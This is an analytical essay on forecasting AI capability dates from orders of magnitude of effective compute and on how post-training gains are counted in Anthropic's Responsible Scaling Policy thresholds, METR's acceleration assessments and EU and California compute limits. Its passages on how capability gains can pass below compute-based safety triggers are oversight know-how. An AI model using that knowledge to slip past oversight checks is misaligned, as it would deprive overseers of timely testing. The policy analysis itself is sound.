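To turn a yearly total in OOMs into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much effective compute the capability requires. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the available compute and the requirement separately. It projects how much computation developers can afford each year from trends in investment and hardware prices, and adjusts this for better algorithms. It then uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed to train a model that matches humans at some transformative task.

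### Five more orders of magnitude

Suppose a capability requires 5 OOMs more effective compute than the best current model has. The wait is R/g years, where R is the required increase in OOMs and g is the growth in OOMs a year. Suppose also that raw compute and pretraining efficiency each add 0.5 OOMs a year, so g is 1.0 before counting post-training.

| Assumption about post-training | OOMs to cover | OOMs a year | Wait (years) |
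|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 OOMs a year | 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 OOMs a year | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 OOMs a year | 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| A single gain of 1 OOM, now | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 OOMs a year, with 2 OOMs added to the requirement | 7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Adding half an OOM a year for post-training, counting from December 2026, moves the date from late 2031 to spring 2030. The earlier date is plausible only if post-training can become worth about 46 times as much training compute as it is now, because 0.5 OOMs a year over 3.3 years comes to 1.7 OOMs.

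The post-training entry matters more if the other drivers slow down. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the compute of the largest training systems is growing 3.55x a year (0.55 OOMs), but would grow only 1.4x a year (0.15 OOMs) once funding stopped rising. If this happened two years into the illustration, the wait would be 6.6 years without post-training and 3.7 years with post-training adding 0.5 OOMs a year. Post-training would then shorten the wait by almost three years instead of 1.7.

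### Gains that happen once

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a real case that resembles the single gain in the table. Epoch AI estimated its advantage over GPT-4o at around 10x, and OpenAI achieved it without much more training compute. A forecaster who saw one such gain in two years could record it as 0.5 OOMs a year, but projecting that rate assumes another gain of the same size every two years.

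Developers can also extend a technique by using more compute for it, but they cannot keep increasing that compute at the initial pace. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, notes that o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute for reasoning training, a pace of 3 OOMs a year. But reasoning training cannot use more than the total compute available, so once it becomes a large part of the total it can grow only about 4x a year (0.6 OOMs). DeepSeek R1's reasoning training took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, when the largest training runs took more than 10^26. At tenfold every four months, a developer starting from R1's level would close that gap in about nine months. By Lambert's figures for late 2026, reinforcement learning takes well over half of the GPU-hours for some models, which suggests that the fast growth is over for those models. Epoch AI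 says progress might still stay fast if most of it came from better data and algorithms.

The best argument for a recurring rate is that developers keep finding new techniques. Instruction tuning, step-by-step prompting, tools and reasoning training each gave a one-time gain, but together they produced years of improvement. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about algorithmic efficiency, where single discoveries look random but the long-run trend looks straight. But the record for post-training is shorter, and *Situational Awareness* calls unhobblings "likely finite". A gain that starts at 0.5 OOMs a year and halves every year never adds up to more than 1 OOM. In the illustration, it gives a wait of 4.1 years, nearly the same as the wait with the single gain.

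### Counting on both sides

Forecasters often derive the requirement of 5 OOMs from the gap in effective compute between two earlier models, assuming that a similar leap in capability needs a similar increase. If the later model also had better post-training, some of the leap came from that rather than from compute and efficiency. A forecaster who counts post-training in future growth but not in the past leap will predict too early a date.

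Aschenbrenner counts roughly 5 OOMs for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and roughly 5 more for the four years after it, with unhobbling on top each time, so his comparison is consistent. A reader who added 2 OOMs for future unhobbling but none for past unhobbling would compare 7 with 5 and conclude that the next leap will be much larger than the last.

Let U be the post-training gain in the past leap and u its future yearly rate, both in OOMs. The wait is then

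(R + U) / (g + u).

With U = 2 and u = 0.5, the wait is 7/1.5, or 4.7 years. Counting post-training on only one side gave 3.3 years, so most of the apparent speed-up came from that mismatch. With U = 2.5, the wait is 5 years, the same as without post-training. In general, adding post-training leaves the date unchanged if U/R equals u/g, and brings it forward only if post-training is growing faster, relative to compute and efficiency, than it did during the past leap.

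Counting the post-training gain on only one side is correct when the requirement describes a model without post-training. The scaling laws behind the Epoch AI model relate compute to how well a pretrained model predicts text, so a requirement derived from them contains no post-training gain. The forecaster should therefore check whether the models used to set the requirement had been through post-training.

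### Why dates can be too early or too late

Several of the errors described earlier make the predicted date too early. If the efficiency trend already includes half of the 0.5 OOMs a year for post-training, the correct total is 1.25 OOMs a year and the wait is 4 years, not 3.3. If the capability also depends on research judgement, and post-training improves judgement by only 0.1 OOMs a year, that part takes 4.5 years however quickly coding improves.

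Other errors make the date too late. Suppose each OOM of compute and efficiency also makes post-training worth another 0.2 OOMs, because stronger models make better use of tools and long reasoning. The total then rises to 1.7 OOMs a year, and the wait falls to 2.9 years.

A gain that opens up a new kind of task can shorten the wait much more, because the old requirement no longer applies. Aschenbrenner thought that doing a remote worker's job would probably require a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one. If only 2 of the 5 OOMs are necessary, the wait in the illustration could be as short as two years, depending on when developers solve the remaining problems with memory, computer use and long tasks. If they don't solve them, the wait could be longer than five years.

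Forecasts that extend past trends have recently underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 by December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous leader. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, but Cotra already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

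### Delisle's audit

Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecast against public data up to June 2025 and found that its estimates mostly held up. Delisle puts unhobbling at roughly 0.56 OOMs a year. The illustration uses Delisle's range of 0.2 to 0.9.

The audit compares this with a target of half an OOM a year, which Delisle presents as a quotation from Aschenbrenner. The quotation does not appear in Aschenbrenner's chapter on counting the OOMs, and the chapter gives no yearly rate for unhobbling in its main text or its 32 footnotes. In the next chapter, Aschenbrenner describes large gains from unhobbling "on top" of 0.5 OOMs a year from algorithmic efficiency, again without a rate. Half an OOM is a reasonable inference from his remark that the gains are of roughly similar magnitude to the other two drivers. Delisle also writes that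 the three drivers yield half an OOM each and "stack" to roughly one OOM a year, but they would add up to 1.5. One OOM is the total for the two drivers that Aschenbrenner counted.

To estimate unhobbling, Delisle collected results published between June 2024 and May 2025. Training techniques typically gave gains of 2x to 5x on particular tasks, and scaffolds and tools gave another 1x to 3x when they worked. Multiplying these ranges gives 2x to 15x, or 0.3 to 1.2 OOMs. Delisle describes 0.56 as the result of stacking the median effects but does not show the calculation.

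Many of the underlying results are not in units of compute. In one, reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, which Delisle counts as a 4.5x jump. Because scores stop at 100%, this ratio could never exceed 6.4x, even if a model without this training would need a million times the compute to catch up. Two other results are a saving in human feedback and a reduction in the time before a model starts to answer. Delisle calls the conversion into effective compute "heuristic and unrigorous", and includes negative findings and a wide range to allow for failures and double counting.

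Delisle's efficiency estimate spreads its gains over too short a period. It multiplies gains from better optimisers, mixture-of-experts designs and better data to get 3.5x to 10x over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 27 months before the end of the audit's data. Over 27 months, the same gains come to about 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, instead of the 0.4 to 0.8 that Delisle reports. Two of the papers used for these gains also predate GPT-4's release, so their gains may already be in the baseline.

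Even with these corrections, the audit could not test whether the three drivers can be added together. That would require predicting a model's performance from the total and comparing the prediction with a measurement. Delisle instead compares each driver with its own expected rate, and a range of 0.2 to 0.9 would fit almost any rate a forecaster might propose. Delisle notes that growth in infrastructure does not guarantee better models and leaves that question outside the audit's scope. The audit is a useful check that 0.5 is not absurd, but a forecaster who uses it still has to choose between a wait of 4.2 years and one of 2.6.

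A later review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), calls counting OOMs unusually well calibrated. It credits Aschenbrenner with correctly predicting that models would learn to think for much longer, and that they would master GPQA, a hard science benchmark, within a generation or two. He deserves that credit, but someone who divided the same progress differently between compute, efficiency and post-training could also have made both predictions.

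### What ten times the effective compute buys

A requirement in OOMs means little without an estimate of how much each OOM improves AI systems. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates this for systems that already match top human researchers. He guesses that each OOM gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, such as going from 2,000th best to 100th. Five OOMs would then give about 240 times as many copies, each running three times as fast and with a rank three million times better.

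Rank is an awkward measure for a system already better than everyone, so Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a profession. He estimates about 1.2 SDs per OOM, with "huge error bars". In a profession of two million people, the best person is roughly 5 SDs above the median. If the same rate holds throughout the human range, 5 OOMs would take a system from the median to past the best person.

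Greenblatt bases the estimate partly on exams. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by between 0.5 SDs (the SAT) and 1.9 SDs (AP calculus), while effective compute rose by perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing the extremes gives a range of 0.3 to 1.9 SDs per OOM. Comparisons with human brain size and with AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself Go, suggest 2 SDs or more. If a capability is 5 SDs away, reaching it takes 5 OOMs at 1 SD per OOM, but 2.5 OOMs at 2 SDs per OOM. At 1.5 OOMs a year, that is 3.3 years or 1.7 years. Adding post-training moved the illustration's date by about as much as the difference between the two.

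All the models in these comparisons had been through post-training. If GPT-4 had better post-training than GPT-3.5, part of its improvement on exams came from that difference, which the 1 to 1.5 OOMs leave out. If the difference were worth another 0.5 OOMs, the same 1 SD would have taken 1.5 to 2 OOMs. A forecaster who applies Greenblatt's rate to a total that includes post-training therefore risks counting post-training in the total but not in the rate.

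The comparison of o1-preview, o1 and o3 has a different problem, which is that Greenblatt counts OOMs of reinforcement learning compute rather than of all training compute. Each model did about 1 SD better than the last in programming and mathematics competitions. But as long as reinforcement learning is a small part of training, a tenfold increase in it barely changes the total, so 1 SD per OOM of reinforcement learning compute is a very different rate from 1 SD per OOM of all training compute.

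Greenblatt also suggests a method that avoids OOMs. If AI systems took two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to the level of its best few, then five more years of progress at the same pace would add 2.5 gaps of that size. This method doesn't require separating compute gains from post-training gains, but it does assume a steady pace. If AI assistance had already sped up research during those two years, the forecaster would have to correct for that before treating their pace as normal.

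### Fast progress in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were improving very quickly on work that a computer can check. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, though it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. METR also estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI assistance had probably driven much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence of the cause.

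Progress on open-ended work is less advanced and harder to track, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its capability index.

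*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If a forecaster uses benchmark tasks to set a requirement of 5 OOMs, doing the same job inside a company may require more, and how much more depends on the size of this gap.

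Fast progress is also consistent with many ways of dividing the growth among its sources, as the AI Futures Project's index showed. Suppose such an index rises 15 points a year and the target is 50 points away. The wait is then 3.3 years, however a forecaster divides the growth. If post-training gains then stop, a forecaster who attributed a third of the rise to them expects a wait of 5 years, while one who counted only compute and efficiency still expects 3.3.

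The same uncertainty remains if growth accelerates. If growth in the illustration rises from 1.0 to 1.9 OOMs a year and stays there, the wait is 2.6 years. If the extra 0.9 comes from a scale-up that lasts only one year, the wait is 4.1 years. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over one recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But developers can use better data in pretraining or post-training, so this does not settle the split between the two either. Data on released models also cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time. Training such a model would help separate the drivers, but a developer has little reason to spend that much on outdated methods.

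## Using the sum in a capability threshold

Safety rules use compute in two ways. Some require developers to test a model or notify a regulator once training passes a certain amount of compute. Others use compute to measure how fast AI is advancing, so that stronger protections apply if progress becomes too fast to manage. A rough estimate is good enough for the first use, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing, but measuring speed requires more accuracy, especially if the rule compares the speed with a fixed number.

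In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has used effective compute both as a trigger and as a measure of speed. From October 2024 to February 2026, it treated post-training gains inconsistently between the two. It left them out of the trigger because it had no good way to measure them, but multiplied an informal estimate of them into the measure of speed.

### Testing after every fourfold increase

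In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, so gains from fine-tuning count. But its example of a way to measure effective compute was loss on a test set, which shows how well a model predicts text. Teaching a model to use a browser or giving it a better scaffold does little to improve that loss, so in practice the quarterly tests had to catch most post-training gains.

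Anthropic also designed the tests to raise the alarm before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a margin of 6x in effective compute. Suppose a model is just below the alarm level when Anthropic tests it. By the next test it could have four times the effective compute, which is two thirds of the dangerous level and leaves a margin of 1.5x. If post-training adds 3x a year, as Anthropic later estimated, three months of gains (1.3x) would fit within that margin, but six months (1.7x) would exceed it.

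Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the 6x buffer. The three-month schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and Anthropic did not think anyone could yet say how large a buffer should be. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer.

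| Version | Compute trigger | Trigger for post-training gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4x in effective compute | Every three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | 4x or more in effective compute, on automated tests in risk-relevant domains | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | No fixed multiple | None of its own; a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model |

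The middle row has a more careful definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement "from a pretrained model on relevant task(s)" equal to that from training the baseline with K times the compute. This is close to a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) restricted to pretrained models. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining using a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. It counted post-training in months because it did "not yet have a metric" for those gains.

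Whether post-training gains are counted affects how often tests happen. By Anthropic's estimates, effective compute grew 11.8x a year without post-training and 35x a year with it. At 11.8x, a model line passes a 4x trigger about every seven months, so the six-month limit prompts a test first. At 35x, it would pass the trigger about every five months, before the limit.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about three and a half months after Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model until then. In an internal Anthropic evaluation where a model must fix a bug or add a feature to open-source software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. Yet Anthropic stated in its documentation that the new model had not reached the 4x trigger.

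Both results can be correct. If scores on the coding evaluation rose 20 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, the 26-point gain would be worth 20x, five times the 4x trigger. It would be worth less than 4x only if scores rose more than 43 points per OOM. Anthropic did not publish the slope, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the real one. The model may also have improved much more at coding than at predicting text in general, in which case a trigger based on general prediction would miss most of the improvement.

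The case shows that a developer can get a large gain in a skill that matters for risk without setting off a trigger based on effective compute. The three-month rule would have required a test anyway, but under the six-month rule that Anthropic adopted in October, too little time would have passed to require one. The case does not show that the model was dangerous or that Anthropic failed to check it. Anthropic lists a capability assessment for Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its past assessments.

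Version 2.0 improved on cases like this by moving to tests in risk-relevant domains, where a jump in coding would count for more. But Anthropic still planned to measure during pretraining, before any fine-tuning for jobs such as fixing bugs. A company could also run the same tests on the finished model, but it would then have to decide how much compute a post-training gain is worth, a conversion Anthropic said it could not make.

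### 35x a year, squared

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic made that conversion. Its AI R&D-5 threshold covered AI systems that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would consider a model to have reached it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. At minimum, Anthropic would then have to protect its models from theft by state-level attackers.

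The numbers date from the 2024 version, where this was one half of a broader threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) made it a threshold of its own. Anthropic put average growth at about 35x a year, so two years' growth in one year would be 35², which it rounded to about 1,000x. A note in the policy gives the ledger:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) = 35.3.

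For the first two factors, Anthropic cites research by Epoch AI. The third is its own "informal estimate", the one that MacAskill and Moorhouse later borrowed. Because the threshold is the square of the yearly total, it contains the square of that estimate:

| Post-training factor | Growth in a year | Threshold (growth squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (left out) | 11.8x | 138x |
| 1.4x | 17x | 288x |
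| 2x | 23.5x | 553x |
| 3x (Anthropic) | 35.3x | 1,245x |
| 5x | 58.8x | 3,457x |
| 8x | 94x | 8,851x |

Leaving out post-training divides the yearly rate by 3 and the threshold by 9. The 8x is the top of Delisle's range for unhobbling. The 1.4x assumes that post-training gave 3x a year only in 2022 and 2023, when nearly all the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues appeared. The average over the six years is then about 1.4x a year, and two average years of growth come to 288x.

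A fair defence of the threshold is that it compares one rate with another. If Anthropic measured the current year with the same three factors and overrated post-training by the same proportion in both periods, the error would cancel. But the policy gave a fixed number, about 1,000x, and Anthropic planned to measure effective compute from pretraining. If pretraining alone had advanced at exactly twice its old pace, Anthropic would have measured growth of 138x and concluded that the threshold was still far away. Reaching 1,000x on that measure would have required pretraining to advance at 2.8 times its old pace. With the 1.4x average and everything counted, the required pace would still have been 2.4 times the old one.

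A high estimate of post-training gains therefore looks cautious in a forecast, because it makes dangerous capabilities seem closer. It has the opposite effect in a threshold like AI R&D-5, where it raised the baseline for normal progress, so AI had to speed it up more before the stronger protections applied.

### From a number to a doubling

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In the new version, Anthropic removed the 35x estimate and described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

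Readers could take that to mean twice the progress in AI or twice the output per researcher. Because of diminishing returns, doubling researchers' output need not double progress. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" that Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. It also had to be plausible that automation of research or engineering caused much of the doubling.

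This created a problem with the baseline. Suppose capability used to rise 15 points a year on some index. Growth in compute then slows, so the index would rise only 7 points a year without help from AI, but with that help it still rises 15. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) excludes this case. Since July, meeting the threshold has required a rate double both the expected rate without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that a steady overall trend may just be continuing, while the threshold is for the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

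A note in the new policy still uses effective compute as an illustration. If normal progress is 9x a year, with 3x from compute and 3x from algorithms, then doubling the rate means about 81x a year. The example has no post-training factor, but this no longer matters much because the rule does not depend on the 81x figure. As with the AI Futures Project's index, doubling the points gained per year also doubles the OOMs gained per year, however many OOMs a point is worth. Anthropic can therefore compare two rates of progress without deciding how much compute a scaffold or a round of reinforcement learning is worth. But it has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

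Crossing the threshold also has different consequences now. Anthropic no longer promises to meet a particular security standard regardless of what its competitors do. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and if Anthropic's risk report on it has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments.

### Has progress doubled?

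By summer 2026, Anthropic was close enough to the new threshold for small differences in measurement to matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached 2x, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

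METR published that review on November 5, together with a longer study of its own. On November 10, Anthropic reported in the amended S-1 filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

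A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. The 1.9-fold acceleration mentioned earlier is measured in points on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

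The unit matters because 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes. Converting it to effective compute means raising the old yearly growth to the power of 1.9. With Anthropic's former baseline of 35.3x, the past year's growth comes to about 870x. If the baseline excludes post-training, it comes to about 110x. Both figures use the same index data, and neither adds information beyond the ratio.

The ratio is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR judges overall, for well-specified tasks only, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it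 would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This evidence is therefore too uncertain to support a rule that depends on whether the ratio is above 2.

METR also had to ask what caused the acceleration, since the policy counts a doubling only if automation may largely explain it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

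The choice of baseline period could also change whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI credits those models with an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. If progress in those months was already 1.2 times the 2018–2024 average, which is the baseline in AI R&D-5, then 1.9 times METR's baseline is about 2.3 times that average. The July version of the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before significant help from AI, which is closer to METR's baseline. Anthropic could therefore have crossed the old threshold, correctly measured, but fallen slightly short of the new one.

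### Legal thresholds in raw FLOP

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, without the efficiency factor. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is 10^26 FLOP.

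Both laws count compute beyond pretraining. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain how to read it, include compute for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning before release. SB 53 explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This matters now that reinforcement learning takes more than half of the GPU-hours for some models. A developer that spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and as much again on reinforcement learning exceeds the European threshold, although neither stage would reach it alone.

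The laws count the compute used for post-training, not the resulting gain. A better prompt or scaffold may take no training compute at all, and longer reasoning uses compute when people run the model. A technique that improves a model as much as 10x more training compute would, but uses only 1% of the training run's compute, adds 1% to the legal total. Changes by other companies can also go uncounted. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues needed less than 1%.

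The models that fall below a fixed FLOP threshold also become more capable every year. If pretraining efficiency improves 3x a year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP matches one that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year for all training, the earlier model would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Epoch's 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year gives a range of 4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

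That range is a good argument against writing effective compute into law. A regulator would have to choose the baseline, the tests and the conversion for post-training, and companies would have reason to dispute each one. Developers can estimate raw FLOP before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The AI Act instead accounts for efficiency by letting the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its benchmark results or number of users, so the FLOP count is only needed to select models for a closer look.

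### Buffers and direct tests

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer for the gains that a compute count misses. A developer would stop scaling or hold back a model while its capabilities were still far enough below the dangerous level to allow for enhancements that people might discover later. This is sound, because a model that is safe at release may not be safe with next year's scaffolds.

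The size of the buffer is hard to set, and it depends heavily on the same estimate as AI R&D-5. For a model that people will use for two years, the buffer has to be 9x if post-training gains are 3x a year, 2x if they are 1.4x a year, and 64x if they are 8x a year. The developer risks false assurance if the buffer is too small and holding back harmless models if it is too large. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model later, so the buffer has to cover a much longer period.

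A developer also has to translate the buffer into a test result. In 2023 Anthropic planned to give models a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic chose 50% to provide the buffer, but whether that gives a 6x margin depends on how fast the pass rate rises with effective compute. If it rises 20 points per OOM, 6x equals about 16 points. If it rises 43 points per OOM, the lowest rate that would keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain below the trigger, 6x equals about 33 points.

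Testing directly for the dangerous ability avoids having to convert post-training gains into effective compute. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was to test models without their safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. If the enhanced model still cannot do the dangerous task, evaluators don't need to know how much compute the enhancements were worth.

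The results of such tests depend on the effort put into them. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A clear pass can also be hard to interpret. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Anthropic explains that those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and that a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results while newer models overtook the ones in the study. For automated research, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey about the use of Anthropic's models.

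Direct capability tests work better with a safety buffer measured in points on the same tests. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can do 60% of a set of tasks, and tests every six months. The developer can apply the newest prompts, tools and fine-tuning to its older models and record how many percentage points they gain in six months. If the largest gain so far is 12 points, the alarm threshold should be 48% or lower. This still assumes that the next six months will bring no larger gain than past periods did, but the developer can check that assumption at every round of tests and doesn't have to convert points into training compute.
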